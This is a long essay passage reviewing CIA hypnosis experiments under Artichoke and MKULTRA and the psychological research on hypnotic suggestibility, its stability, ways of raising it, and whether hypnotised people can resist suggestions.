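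Allen wanted to do more with hypnosis than make secretaries comply. Unredacted's *Project Artichoke, or the CIA Attempt to Create a Manchurian Candidate* (2010) quotes a memo of 22 January 1954 on whether a person could "be made to perform an act of attempted assassination involuntarily". The intended victim was a foreign politician or, if necessary, an American official. According to Marks, the agency had in mind as the assassin a 35-year-old foreigner who had worked for a friendly secret service but had since changed sides. The ARTICHOKE team would seize him at a social event, hypnotise him without his consent, and send him to make the attempt. He would then be arrested.

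No one had a reliable way of hypnotising an unwilling person, and the team would have had only a short time with the subject. The team agreed to try anyway, and noted that whether he went through with the act didn't matter to the project. The operation never took place.

### The staged shooting

The CIA's *Hypnotic Experimentation and Research, 10 February 1954* (1954) describes how Allen rehearsed a killing in the office less than three weeks after that memo. He put one woman into a deep hypnotic sleep and told another, also hypnotised, to wake her by any means. He told her that if she failed, she would be so enraged that she would not hesitate to "kill", and would pick up a nearby pistol and fire it at the sleeper. She had earlier said she was afraid of firearms, but she obeyed. Afterwards both women claimed to remember nothing. When Allen offered the gun to the woman who had fired it,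 she refused to touch it and denied that anything of the kind had happened.

The pistol was an unloaded air pistol. Marks says she had no way of knowing it was unloaded, but she did know she was in one of her employer's offices, with a colleague running the session. The comparison with her waking behaviour has the same flaw as Young's snake experiment. Under hypnosis she had firm orders and a story that explained them, whereas when awake she was simply handed a gun. Allen seems to have understood the problem. According to Marks, he felt he had proved only that an impressionable young volunteer would obey a legitimate authority when she may have sensed that nothing terrible would follow. Orne and Evans reached much the same view of their students in Sydney six years later.

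The memo is also less positive than the usual retelling. Some subjects were beginning to lose confidence in themselves, and one was reluctant to continue because she doubted that the sessions had any useful purpose.

Most of the CIA's plans depended on amnesia, because an agent who remembered his orders could reveal them, but the results were poor. *Secrets of the CIA's Project Artichoke Hypnosis Experiment* (2009), a post on an anonymous blog, transcribes a memo of 20 April 1954 by Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKULTRA. In it, Gottlieb calls a demonstration of hypnosis "only partially successful" because it had not produced amnesia or much improved recall. A blog is a weak source for a secret document, but Marks lists a memo of the same date in his notes. He also reports that Gottlieb brought a hypnosis researcher, Alden Sears, to Washington that year to perform for agency officials.

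Allen's solution was what he called "terminal experiments". In one plan, the CIA would recruit an agent in a friendly country, give him information under hypnosis and tell him to forget it. It would then denounce him to the local police as a dangerous communist and see whether the amnesia lasted under torture. The man would have believed his life was in danger, which would have removed the main doubt about the snake and acid experiments. Planning was well advanced by the summer of 1954, when an official, probably the local station chief, had second thoughts. Marks found no sign that the test went ahead. Sears, who studied hypnosis in students for the CIA, wrote in 1957 that the experiments still needed "could not be handled in the University situation".

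### What the officers concluded

At the end of 1954 the CIA's director took this research away from Allen and gave it to Gottlieb, whose staff had less faith in a hypnotised assassin. John Gittinger, the psychologist who handled hypnosis for MKULTRA, told Marks that any psychologist or preacher can get control over certain kinds of people, but that predictable, absolute control over a particular individual isn't possible. He saw little use for hypnosis because people who respond to it can be brought to do the same things in other ways, and the rest can't be brought to do anything.

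Another MKULTRA veteran gave Marks an objection that would hold even if hypnosis worked very well. A killer under complete control could not handle anything the hypnotist had not foreseen, while one left free to adapt could also change his mind. The veteran had seen a similar difficulty in a proposal to protect couriers in the Soviet Union by making them forget their secrets on arrest. The amnesia needed a trigger, but the police might not use the expected words, and if the trigger was the feel of handcuffs, a metal watchband could set it off. These are good reasons to doubt that a hypnotist could programme someone in advance, but they apply less to a persuader who stays in contact with the target and can respond to events.

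Experts disagreed about whether hypnosis could produce a programmed assassin. Milton Kline, an unpaid consultant on the CIA's hypnosis research whose cases of abuse Orne had disputed, told Marks that it could be done, though not consistently or by every hypnotist. He said he could create one in six months. Gittinger said that "you could find an expert who would agree with everything," and he found that equally distinguished experts rejected Kline's claim.

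The agency kept trying despite its doubts. In 1959 an important double agent told his case officer that he was afraid to return home because he might not withstand interrogation. An MKULTRA official, almost certainly Gittinger, judged him a better-than-average hypnotic subject but did not expect hypnosis to produce useful amnesia. The official's office recommended it anyway, partly to gain experience, but the committee responsible did not approve it.

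In 1960 Gottlieb's department and the counterintelligence staff began a joint programme to hypnotise people quickly without their knowledge, give them lasting amnesia and plant lasting suggestions. They paid an outside consultant $9,000 to develop the rapid method. Gittinger said it worked "fantastically" on some people and not on others. The only field test on record was in Mexico City in July 1963. Two case officers lured a low-level agent to a motel and tipped his chair back so that a hypnotist could rush in from the next room. The hypnotist froze, and the officers told the agent they had heard a noise and were protecting him.

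### Missing files and conflicting claims

This record of failure is incomplete, because the CIA destroyed most of its MKULTRA files in 1973. The U.S. Senate's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) includes a statement by the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, about seven boxes that survived because another office had stored them. They covered 149 subprojects, including eight on hypnosis, two of which combined it with drugs. But the boxes held mostly financial papers, such as vouchers and approvals for payments, so we can learn more from them about what the agency paid for than about what it found.

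The surviving records also contradict one another. The CIA's 1975 review found no record that anyone had used hypnosis in the field, but it searched only the security office's files and warned that many had been destroyed. A 1952 report to the director, which the National Security Archive summarises, describes officers from the security and medical offices interrogating suspected double agents with drugs and hypnosis. The officers called the operations "entirely successful" and reported that a posthypnotic suggestion had left one man with total amnesia. But they were judging their own operations, and they had no way to tell what hypnosis added to the drugs. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that words alone can override anyone's will.

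Tom O'Neill, a journalist, argues that the CIA misled Congress when it called MKULTRA a failure. In Rev's *MKUltra Congressional Hearing*, a transcript of a House hearing held almost fifty years after the Senate's, he describes a 1956 report by Louis Jolyon West, a psychiatrist working for the agency. West claimed to have used hypnotic suggestion to replace the memory of a real event with that of a fictional one, in experiments that also involved LSD and other drugs. O'Neill says the version Congress received left this claim out.

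If so, Congress did not get an honest account of what West had told the agency. But West was reporting his own success to the people who paid him, and nobody seems to have independently checked his claim. A false memory would be a serious deception and might lead someone to act on a false belief, but it would not make him do something he knew to be wrong.

What we know of the CIA's later work makes it unlikely that the destroyed files recorded a success, at least for hypnosis. If the agency had learned in the 1950s how to control people reliably, it would hardly have paid a consultant in 1960 to find a faster way of hypnotising them, or tipped a man out of his chair in a motel in 1963. Stephen Kinzer, Gottlieb's biographer, told the House hearing that Gottlieb concluded in the early 1960s that mind control did not exist. Kinzer added that Gottlieb may have been right only about his own time,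 because neuroscience and artificial intelligence have advanced so much since then.

### The Human Ecology Fund

Some of the best evidence against the hypnotist's power came from research that the CIA helped to pay for. In a footnote to their snake and acid paper, Orne and Evans acknowledge grants from the US Air Force and the Human Ecology Fund, formerly the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. Gottlieb testified in 1983 that the society served as "a funding mechanism" that hid the CIA's part in the projects it supported. The society also paid for Ewen Cameron's experiments in Montreal, in which he subjected psychiatric patients to drugs, electroshock and prolonged sleep to try to reprogramme their minds.

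The footnote doesn't show that Orne and Evans knew where the money came from. Senator Edward Kennedy said at the 1977 hearing that the CIA often funded leading researchers without their knowledge. Denials aren't conclusive either. Sears maintained that he thought he was dealing with a private foundation, but a CIA document described him as aware of the project's real purpose.

Orne and Evans never claimed that hypnosis was harmless, and they described their experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it. Both are reasons to trust the study, even though an agency with a working method of control might be glad to see hypnosis made to look harmless.

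## Measured differences in suggestibility and how stable they are

The rapid method of hypnosis that the CIA paid for in 1960 worked very well on some people and failed on others. By then, psychologists at Stanford University had begun to measure such differences by giving students a fixed set of suggestions after an induction and counting how many each student responded to. This count is a person's hypnotic suggestibility, which many researchers call hypnotisability. Differences in suggestibility bear on whether hypnosis could override the will of most people or only a few.

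### Twelve suggestions

Many researchers still prefer the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C, which Weitzenhoffer and Hilgard published in 1962. After the induction, the hypnotist gives twelve suggestions and scores each one pass or fail from the person's behaviour. The first is that an outstretched hand is getting heavy and sinking. A later one is that a mosquito is buzzing nearby. In another, the hypnotist tells the person they can no longer smell anything, then has them sniff ammonia. Two of the suggestions involve simple movements, two are challenge suggestions, such as that an arm is as stiff as an iron bar, and the other eight are for changes in perception, memory or thought.

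Lichtenberg, Shapira and colleagues (2009), in *Israeli Norms for the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C*, gave a Hebrew version of the scale to 169 volunteers and compared the results with those from six other countries. The table gives the percentage of people who passed each suggestion in four of the samples.

| Suggestion | United States (203 people) | Mexico (513) | Netherlands (135) | Israel, in Hebrew (169) |
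|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand sinks | 92 | 96 | 87 | 90 |
| The hands move apart | 88 | 89 | 89 | 86 |
| A mosquito is nearby | 48 | 73 | 34 | 51 |
| A taste in the mouth | 46 | 70 | 26 | 38 |
| An arm too stiff to bend | 45 | 81 | 47 | 67 |
| A dream | 44 | 39 | 32 | 56 |
| A return to childhood | 43 | 58 | 37 | 48 |
| An arm that will not move | 36 | 65 | 39 | 58 |
| No smell from ammonia | 19 | 78 | 18 | 30 |
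| A voice that is not there | 9 | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| Failing to see something present | 9 | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| A posthypnotic suggestion | 27 | 70 | 18 | 26 |
| *Average score out of 12* | 5.19 | 7.56 | 4.31 | 5.62 |

Nearly everyone passes the two movement suggestions. Very few people hear a voice that isn't there, even though everyone tested volunteered and risks nothing by going along. A hypnotist trying to make one particular person hallucinate would usually fail.

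The gap between Mexico and the Netherlands may come as much from translation, recruitment or scoring as from differences between the people tested. The Israeli volunteers had answered notices on campuses and in the press, or were taking a course in hypnosis, so they are hardly representative of the country. Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, say that the Harvard group scale, a similar test for groups, may also not represent the normal population well.

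How many people count as highly suggestible depends on the cutoff researchers use. By convention, about 15–20% of people are high scorers, another 15–20% are low scorers and the rest are in between, according to *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion*, a review by Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues (2020). *Neurophenomenology of near-death experience memory in hypnotic recall*, which used Form C, counts scores of 8 or more as high and 4 or less as low. By that rule, 27% of the Hebrew-speaking sample scored high and 34% scored low. With a cutoff of 9, the usual one on the Harvard scale, 12% scored high. Nobody in the sample passed all twelve suggestions.

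Scores also depend on the scoring rules. The scale's designers allowed the hypnotist to stop after three failures in a row, but Lichtenberg's group gave everyone all twelve suggestions. When the group recalculated the scores as if testing had stopped after three straight failures, 39 of the 169 people lost between one and five points.

Some people may respond to a suggestion just to be polite. To test this, experimenters left people apparently alone with taped suggestions and filmed them with a hidden camera. Suggestible people kept responding, while people told to fake hypnosis responded less and did many more things unrelated to the suggestions. Lynn and colleagues conclude that compliance contributes to some responses but can't explain them all.

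### The same people 25 years later

In an early follow-up published in 1974, Morgan, Johnson and Hilgard retested 85 of the Stanford students after 8 to 12 years. The old and new scores correlated at .60. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone had kept exactly the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean the old scores didn't help predict the new ones.

The longest follow-up is Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989), *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period*. Fifty people who had taken an earlier version of the scale, Form A, as students between 1958 and 1962 took it again in 1970 and 1985. Their scores correlated at .64 over the first ten years or so, .82 over the next fifteen and .71 over the whole 25. The average score did not change significantly, and half of the people's scores changed by one point or less on the 12-point scale. Moss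 (2026), in *Philip Zimbardo's Contributions to the Field of Hypnosis*, compares this stability to the stability found in research on intelligence.

Even with a correlation of .71, one person's rank can change considerably. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and someone first scores higher than 90% of the group. The best guess for their rank 25 years later is about the 82nd percentile, with roughly a two-in-three chance that it falls between the 58th and the 95th. They have about a 90% chance of still being above average. Only about half of the people who start in the top 15% would still be in it. If one person outscores another at the start, there is about a three-in-four chance that they still do 25 years later.

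These calculations use .71, but with only 50 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .54 to .83.

The 1989 paper cautions that correlations can't show why people's scores are stable. Genes may be part of the reason. Hypnosis and Suggestion's web page *Modification of suggestibility* cites a 1973 study in which identical twins were more alike in suggestibility than non-identical twins. Expectations may also contribute, since a person who failed most of the suggestions at 19 may remember this at 45 and expect to fail again.

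In *Is hypnotic suggestibility a stable trait?*, Fassler, Lynn and Knox (2008) challenged the idea that suggestibility is largely fixed. They tested people twice, and scores fell significantly the second time, when participants had become less engaged with the procedure. In both sessions, people's expectations and what they experienced during the session accounted for a sizable portion of the differences in response.

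The fall in average scores doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford results, since the correlation would still be 1 if everyone lost exactly two points. But it suggests that a score partly reflects how much effort someone puts in on the day. The finding about expectations is harder to interpret, because people who respond strongly to suggestions may already know this about themselves. To find out whether expectations cause the response, experimenters have to change people's expectations and measure how they then respond.

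### Attempts to raise suggestibility

In 1967 David Wilson used a trick to make people believe they could experience whatever he suggested. For example, he suggested that the room was turning red while secretly giving it a faint red tinge. These people later scored much higher on suggestibility than a comparison group. Lynn and colleagues report that two later studies replicated the result and a third did not. In one of the successful replications, 73% of participants scored high after the trick and none scored low. The effect is far larger than the usual drift in scores over 25 years, but the failed replication makes it hard to know how much to trust it.

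Other psychologists tried training. The Carleton Skills Training Program corrects myths about hypnosis, encourages people to expect success, and teaches them how to interpret suggestions and use their imagination. Participants also watch a film of someone responding well, and then practise. Lynn and colleagues count at least 15 studies in which the program worked. Between 25% and 50% of low scorers who completed the training later scored high, and some gains lasted up to two and a half years.

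Sceptics suspect that trained people have mainly learned what the experimenter wants. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, the psychologist John Kihlstrom says that compliance was present throughout the Carleton programme. Lynn and colleagues answer that compliance can't easily explain gains that carry over to other settings, but they also want more research on demand characteristics. Both could be partly right, since telling people how to interpret a suggestion might help them feel its effect and also teach them how to pass the test.

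Scores can also fall quickly. Kihlstrom describes a 1964 study in which Barber and Calverley tested student nurses twice. Before the second test, the experimenters told one group that the study would be worthless if they didn't try, and their scores rose. A supervisor told the other group that the hospital's doctors thought the nurses were too gullible and that their responses in the study proved it, and their scores "dropped to the floor". If a scolding can stop people from responding, suggestion does not simply bypass what they want. But Kihlstrom thinks the study measured little more than ordinary compliance.

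Drugs have generally done little to raise suggestibility. But Lynn and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which one drug did raise it, and oxytocin increased the response to some suggestions in Bryant and Hung's experiment.

More recent studies have stimulated the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and control. *The Prefrontal Cortex and Suggestion* describes a 2013 experiment by Dienes and Hutton on people of medium suggestibility. Five minutes of magnetic pulses to this area raised their response to suggestions by 6%, compared with pulses to the top of the head. Participants had the same expectations in both conditions, so expectation probably doesn't explain the difference. In a trial with 33 people, Perri and Di Filippo (2022) report a rise of 15.4% after a weak electric current, in *Alteration of hypnotic experience following transcranial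 electrical stimulation*.

The largest of these trials took place at Stanford. According to the university's own account, *Scientists use high-tech brain stimulation to make people more hypnotizable* (Bai, 2024), researchers recruited 80 patients with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and excluded anyone who was already highly suggestible. Half received two 46-second bursts of magnetic pulses, aimed using a scan of each patient's brain, and the other half received a sham treatment. Neither the patients nor the clinicians who tested them knew who had received the real treatment.

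The treated patients gained roughly one point on a 10-point scale, and the sham group did not change. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant immediately after the treatment, and it had disappeared an hour later. Nolan Williams, one of the senior researchers, said "We finally cracked the code on how to do it", which seems too strong for such a small, brief effect. A persuader limited to words and images couldn't use this method, because it requires a machine against the target's head.

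None of these studies tested whether people became more willing to do things they objected to. Someone whose score rises from 4 to 9 responds to more of the test's harmless suggestions, but could be just as likely as before to refuse a harmful one.

### How little the hypnotist matters

Lynn and colleagues call it "pure myth" that the success of hypnosis depends on the hypnotist's skill, though 79% of students surveyed in several countries agreed that it does. They cite a 1976 study in which people tested by inexperienced experimenters scored close to the published norms. In Israel, people tested by three different hypnotists had average scores of 5.77, 5.27 and 5.69, differences small enough to be chance. Fassler, Lynn and Knox found that people who heard the procedure on audiotape responded as well as those who received it live.

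Kihlstrom retells a story about George Estabrooks, a psychologist who tried to interest American intelligence agencies in using hypnotised spies. In the 1920s Estabrooks made the first recording of a hypnotic induction, to standardise his experiments. One day he put on a record, left the room and came back to find his subject deeply hypnotised, but later discovered that he had played a recording of a Swiss yodeller by mistake. The story, which Martin Orne loved to tell, may have been embellished, but it reasonably illustrates how much the response to hypnosis depends on the subject.

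The comparison of hypnotists is weaker evidence than it seems, because a standard scale makes them all follow the same script, which gives a gifted hypnotist little chance to do better. Studies that vary the induction are a better test of technique. Several reviews have found no systematic evidence that some inductions work better than others, and in one experiment people who pedalled an exercise bicycle during the induction responded as well as people who relaxed. But results vary a good deal between studies, and Lynn and colleagues acknowledge that a hypnotist who seems authoritative or builds rapport may do somewhat better.

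What people hear about the procedure can also change how strongly they respond. In one study, people responded more when the experimenter called an induction "hypnosis" than when he called it "relaxation". In another, people responded less to hypnosis described as a trance than to hypnosis described in a way that stressed cooperation. Telling people beforehand to think less critically worked better than telling them to relax. These are modest adjustments by human hypnotists, so they don't show what a much more capable persuader could do.

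The induction itself has some effect. In 1961 Weitzenhoffer and Sjoberg gave people 17 suggestions both with and without an induction, and published the raw data. According to Kihlstrom, the two sets of scores correlated at .79, so largely the same people responded in both conditions. The induction raised scores by d = .80 (the difference between the two averages divided by a measure of how widely scores vary), which psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

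Lynn and colleagues call the effect of an induction "very small". They report that it usually adds 1.5 to 2 suggestions on a 12-point scale, and that two studies found no benefit. Much of this disagreement is about words, because d = .80 comes to roughly two suggestions on the Stanford scale, where scores typically have a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 points. That is a strong result for a psychology experiment, but it is far less than stage hypnotists claim, and it does not turn most low scorers into high scorers.

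### Is a highly suggestible person gullible?

The word "suggestible" covers several tendencies. One person feels her arm grow heavy when a hypnotist says it is. Another changes his account of a robbery when a detective asks a leading question, a tendency psychologists call interrogative suggestibility. A third feels less pain after taking a sugar pill, and a fourth buys whatever the salesman recommends. If people with one of these tendencies usually had the others, the best hypnotic subjects would also be easy for swindlers and propagandists to fool.

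Psychologists often say that different kinds of suggestibility are only weakly related. Kihlstrom agrees that hypnotic response isn't related to every kind, but he told Cosmic Pancakes that researchers have talked a lot about measuring the links and done very little of it. The usual claim may well be right, but psychologists repeat it more confidently than the evidence warrants.

Orne's postcard experiment provides some evidence on obedience, since people who responded strongly to hypnosis were no more obliging than people who did not respond to it.

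The relation to placebos is more disputed. Irving Kirsch, a psychologist who has worked on both subjects, describes hypnosis as a "nondeceptive placebo", meaning that it works through expectation but without deception. Kihlstrom objects that hypnosis can relieve pain more than a placebo does, a result from Orne's laboratory that Kirsch himself later replicated. Brain stimulation studies give another reason to separate the two. According to *The Prefrontal Cortex and Suggestion*, magnetic pulses to the left prefrontal cortex increased hypnotic response in Dienes and Hutton's experiment, but in another study, pulses to the left or right side completely blocked the pain relief that people got from expecting a treatment to work. If both effects depended on expectation in the same way, the pulses should have moved them in the same direction. The two studies differed in other ways, though, including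 how long the stimulation lasted and what the participants had to do.

Personality tests are also a poor guide to who will respond. In one study, the five main personality traits and gender together accounted for only about 6% of the differences in hypnotic suggestibility. A tendency to become absorbed in experiences correlates with suggestibility at about .21, but this falls to .12 when people take the two tests in apparently unrelated sessions, perhaps because people who see the tests as related try to appear consistent. Proneness to fantasy has a slightly stronger correlation, around .30. Large studies have not found that highly suggestible people have unusual attention skills, although hypnosis is popularly seen as intense concentration.

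Someone looking for highly suggestible people therefore couldn't reliably pick them out from a personality profile. The best predictor is how a person responds to suggestions without a hypnotic induction, so the searcher would mostly have to give people suggestions and watch what they do.

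## Effects of suggestion on pain, reading and the feeling of control

Highly suggestible people sometimes respond to suggestion in ways that look impossible to achieve by trying. The best-studied example involves reading in the Stroop task, where people have to name the colour of a word on a screen and ignore its meaning. They take longer to answer when the word "green" appears in red than when a neutral word such as "flower" does, even though they know the word is irrelevant. Psychologists call this delay Stroop interference and usually explain it by saying that skilled readers can't help reading a word they are looking at.

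In 2002 Amir Raz and his colleagues gave highly suggestible people a posthypnotic suggestion that words would look like meaningless characters from a foreign script. According to *Application of the ex-Gaussian function to the effect of the word blindness suggestion*, this effectively eliminated the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. People of low suggestibility did not improve. Kihlstrom told Cosmic Pancakes that other researchers had tried to eliminate the effect by suggesting colour blindness, which doesn't work. He thinks Raz's result matters well beyond hypnosis because it implies that people can regain control over a process, such as reading, that practice has made automatic.

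Several independent laboratories have replicated the effect, though they usually find a smaller one. Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference*, report that the suggestion repeatedly halves the interference in highly suggestible people. Raz and Irving Kirsch found in 2006 that the suggestion also works without a hypnotic induction if people are highly suggestible.

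It isn't clear how they reduce the interference. They probably still take in the words, because a suggestion that they had lost the ability to read did not reduce it. The suggestion apparently has to describe the words as gibberish. Palfi and his colleagues asked people who were not hypnotised to look away from the word or blur their vision. Both cut the interference substantially, but neither made people faster at naming the colour of mismatched words, which the suggestion does. People may also reduce the interference in more than one way. *Now You See One Letter, Now You See Meaningless Symbols* (Perri, Bianco and colleagues, 2021) tested a suggestion to focus only on the central letter and another to see meaningless symbols. Both reduced errors, but through different brain processes.

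### Doing the same thing on purpose

None of this shows that the suggestion gave people an ability they otherwise lacked. Testing that requires asking the same people to produce the effect deliberately. In *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, Palfi, Parris and colleagues did this with highly suggestible students. They hypnotised each student, gave the suggestion, and then had the student do the Stroop task under three conditions, in random order: with the suggestion active, with it inactive, and while deliberately imagining the words as gibberish. They stressed that the deliberate imagining was not hypnosis and that the student could do it at will.

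After a pilot, the researchers registered a plan for a larger experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick the analysis that gives the most favourable result. The table gives the average interference in milliseconds.

| Experiment | No suggestion | Suggestion | Deliberate imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (30 students) | 60 | 26 | about 50 |
| Registered experiment (48 students) | 100 | 72 | 68 |

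In the pilot, suggestion seemed to work better than imagination. The researchers then reworded their instructions to make it clearer that students could do voluntarily what they had done under hypnosis, and in the registered experiment the advantage disappeared. Students still felt less control over the words seeming meaningless with the suggestion, rating it at about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.1 when they imagined it. Those who gained most from the suggestion also tended to gain most from imagining (the correlation was .70), so they may well have used the same mental strategy in both conditions.

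The registered experiment deserves more weight than the pilot, but it doesn't settle the matter. The researchers calculated that the results were nearly four times as likely if the two methods worked equally well as if suggestion worked better, which counts as moderate evidence. The students also reported feeling slightly hypnotised when they were only meant to be imagining, so the conditions may have differed less than intended. Kihlstrom objects that all the students were highly suggestible, and he would expect other people to do poorly with either method. That seems right, so most people probably couldn't get rid of the interference if told to imagine it away. But those who can may only have learned from the suggestion how to use an ability they already had.

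Other experiments have found a larger gap between suggestion and imagination. In a 2004 study, highly suggestible people felt more pain when a hypnotist suggested heat than when the experimenter asked them to imagine it. In a 2000 study, a suggestion to see colour in a grey pattern affected both sides of a brain region involved in vision, while a request to imagine the colour affected only the right side. Palfi and colleagues are not convinced, because neither study measured what people expected. Someone who knows that the experimenter is interested in hypnosis may hold back a little when asked only to imagine.

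### Pain and skin

Pain is a more useful test than reading because people badly want to be rid of it and usually can't stop it by deciding to. In the experiment in *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, people rated their pain at 46 on average after neutral suggestions, 40 after suggestions of relief and 56 after suggestions that the pain would get worse. The more suggestible they were, the more their ratings changed, with correlations of .56 for relief and .68 for added pain. According to *Complex Role of Hypnotizability in the Cognitive Control of Pain*, suggestibility predicts how much relief people get from suggestions, with or without hypnosis.

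A fall from 46 to 40 is not very large, and results in patients are also modest. *A Systematic Review of Hypnosis for Clinical Pain Relief* (Yim and Derbyshire, 2026) combined 57 studies, with 4,572 participants in total, that compared hypnosis with no active alternative. Average pain afterwards was a third of a standard deviation lower in patients who received hypnosis than in the comparison patients. If pain scores follow a bell curve, the average hypnosis patient had less pain than about 63% of the comparison patients.

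Some of this benefit may come from the time and attention patients receive rather than from the suggestions. *Adjunctive use of hypnosis for clinical pain* is a meta-analysis of trials that added hypnosis to other care. Its main analysis found a benefit for chronic pain, but not in trials where comparison patients received as much time and attention as the hypnosis patients. The other comparisons did not change. The meta-analysis also found no consistent link between suggestibility and pain relief, unlike laboratory studies, but it had too few trials to test this properly.

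If suggestion relieves pain only in proportion to suggestibility, a hospital can offer it to everyone and expect large effects in a few patients. But pain is measured by self-report, and a patient can report less than he feels out of politeness. Changes in the skin are harder to explain that way. Kihlstrom cites a 1952 case in which a doctor named Mason successfully used hypnosis on a patient with a congenital skin disease that had resisted all other treatment. A 1962 experiment used suggestion to alter a rash similar to the one poison ivy causes. Even Nicholas Spanos, a psychologist known for his scepticism about hypnosis, reported that suggestion got rid of warts.

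Skin changes caused by suggestion, such as the disappearance of warts, are probably the best examples of words affecting something people can't change by trying. Kihlstrom says these changes don't happen every time or to everyone, and he suspects that the most reliable way to produce them is to hypnotise highly suggestible people before making the suggestion. They also involve parts of the body that no one controls voluntarily, so being able to give people a rash wouldn't help a persuader get them to hand over money.

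### Why responses feel involuntary

In *Hypnotic Involuntariness*, Lynn, Rhue and Weekes (1990) credit Kirsch with separating three things that a hypnotised person could mean by saying that his arm moved by itself. He may have been unable to do otherwise, even if he wanted to. The movement may have happened without effort, though he could have stopped it. Or he may only have felt that he was not doing it himself. Of the three, only the first would give the hypnotist the power that people fear.

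Dissociation theories say that hypnosis separates parts of the mind that usually work together. In Ernest Hilgard's version, a barrier resembling amnesia separates the part that controls action from the part that monitors it, so the person moves his own arm without noticing that he is doing so. Dissociated control theory, which Lush and Dienes reject, says that a suggestion triggers an action directly, as a red light triggers an experienced driver's braking. If that theory is right, a hypnotised person should have real trouble resisting a suggestion, because the executive control he needs to resist has weakened.

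Irene Hoyt and Kihlstrom tested whether posthypnotic responses are automatic by giving people an ordinary instruction to respond to one digit on a screen and a posthypnotic suggestion to respond to another. If the suggestion had worked automatically, people should have followed it whenever it conflicted with the instruction. Instead, some people favoured the suggestion and others the instruction, and they were faster and more accurate on the one they favoured. They seemed to be dividing their attention between two tasks, as people do without hypnosis. The Stroop results are also hard to explain by dissociated control, because weakening a person's executive control seems unlikely to help with a task that requires so much of it.

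If dissociation explains hypnosis, we might expect people who often feel detached or absent-minded in daily life to respond more to suggestion. Green, Lynn and colleagues (2020), in *Hypnotic Responsiveness and Dissociation*, tested 156 students and found that most measures of dissociation did not correlate significantly with their response. One measure of detachment helped predict it, as did absorption and the students' expectations of how well they would respond. This is only indirect evidence, because a brief dissociation during hypnosis needn't have much to do with a lifelong tendency to dissociate.

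Cold control theory distinguishes an intention from a thought about that intention. In this theory, a hypnotic response is intentional, so someone who hears a suggested mosquito is deliberately imagining a buzz but mistakenly thinks he isn't imagining anything. If the theory is right, a person can do nothing under hypnosis that he couldn't also do on purpose, except experience the act as unintentional. This is why Palfi and colleagues compared suggestion with deliberate imagination.

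Some independent evidence supports this. Experienced meditators, who practise noticing their own intentions, tend to be less hypnotisable, while alcohol makes people more responsive to suggestion. But alcohol impairs many things besides awareness of intentions, so other theories can explain that result too. Kihlstrom regards cold control as a variety of dissociation theory, which also predicts that people lose track of what they intend. He adds that cold control doesn't explain how a skilled reader can see a familiar word as gibberish.

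Cold control implies that a hypnotised person's actions still serve his own goals. But someone who doesn't know he is holding his arm stiff might not know how to stop, so he may not always be able to use the control he retains.

### Expectation and role

Lynn and colleagues prefer an explanation that starts from what people believe about hypnosis. Most people expect to be passive and respond automatically, and the hypnotist encourages this by saying that their hand is rising instead of asking them to raise it. A cooperative person has to work out that he must lift the hand himself, perhaps by imagining a balloon tied to it, while feeling as if the balloon is lifting it. People who wait passively for their hand to rise generally fail the suggestion.

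Small changes in a suggestion affect how voluntary the response feels. In three studies, people moved as much in response to permissive wording ("you may begin to notice...") as to commands, but rated their movements as more voluntary when the wording was permissive. Arm movements also feel less voluntary when the arm sinks than when it rises, presumably because gravity makes it easier to believe that something is pulling the arm down.

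People sometimes use the word "involuntary" rather loosely when they rate their responses. Between a fifth and a third said that they responded mostly involuntarily to plain instructions, which did not suggest that anything would happen by itself. People do something similar in Simon Says when they lift a hand despite knowing the rules. Between 15% and 25% described even their failure to respond to a suggestion as involuntary.

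Lynn and colleagues think hypnotised people sincerely experience their actions as involuntary, because they want to and because everything about the session encourages them to. They therefore expect people to keep control of their behaviour, and to use that control to act in whatever way seems right for a hypnotised person.

In 1954, Seymour Fisher suggested to 13 people that they would scratch an ear whenever they heard the word "psychology", and all of them did so when he tested them. He then gave the impression that the experiment was over and used the word while chatting with a colleague. Nine people stopped responding. When he made it seem that the experiment was still going on, seven of the nine started again. Their response apparently depended on whether they thought the experiment was still going on, not just on hearing the word.

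Amnesia also depends on what people think hypnosis requires. When experimenters pressed people to remember, about half of those with amnesia still said they couldn't. Spanos and two colleagues instead told them that a hidden part of their mind remembered the words, and everyone recalled the words when the hypnotist addressed this part. In another experiment, they told people that they had two hidden parts, one that remembered the abstract words and one that remembered the concrete words, and people recalled each kind when the hypnotist addressed the matching part.

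The words had clearly not been erased, but people may not have been able to remember them just by deciding to, because the story about a hidden self might have helped them remember. Kihlstrom points out that people are not very good at forgetting on instruction, and that trying to suppress a thought usually makes it come back more strongly, which doesn't happen after posthypnotic amnesia. Suggestion may therefore help people forget in a way that effort doesn't, even though they can get the memories back.

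### Telling or paying people to resist

The most direct test of control is to ask hypnotised people not to respond to a suggestion. Young and Wells had reached opposite conclusions about whether such people could resist. Hilgard thought Wells had distorted his result by choosing people who had already failed to resist. In 1963 Hilgard tested 12 fairly suggestible people on suggestions they had responded to on two earlier days. He asked them to resist two of six suggestions and did not say whether he expected them to succeed. Six resisted both, five resisted one and one resisted neither. Many reported feeling torn.

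Levitt, who had also asked people to cut up flags, ran a series of experiments with Elgan Baker in which a "resistance instructor" offered each person between $5 and $100 not to do what the hypnotist suggested. In four studies, between 33% and 53% of people failed to resist. Of 12 people who scored 11 or 12 on the 12-point Harvard scale, six did what the hypnotist suggested despite bribes of up to $100.

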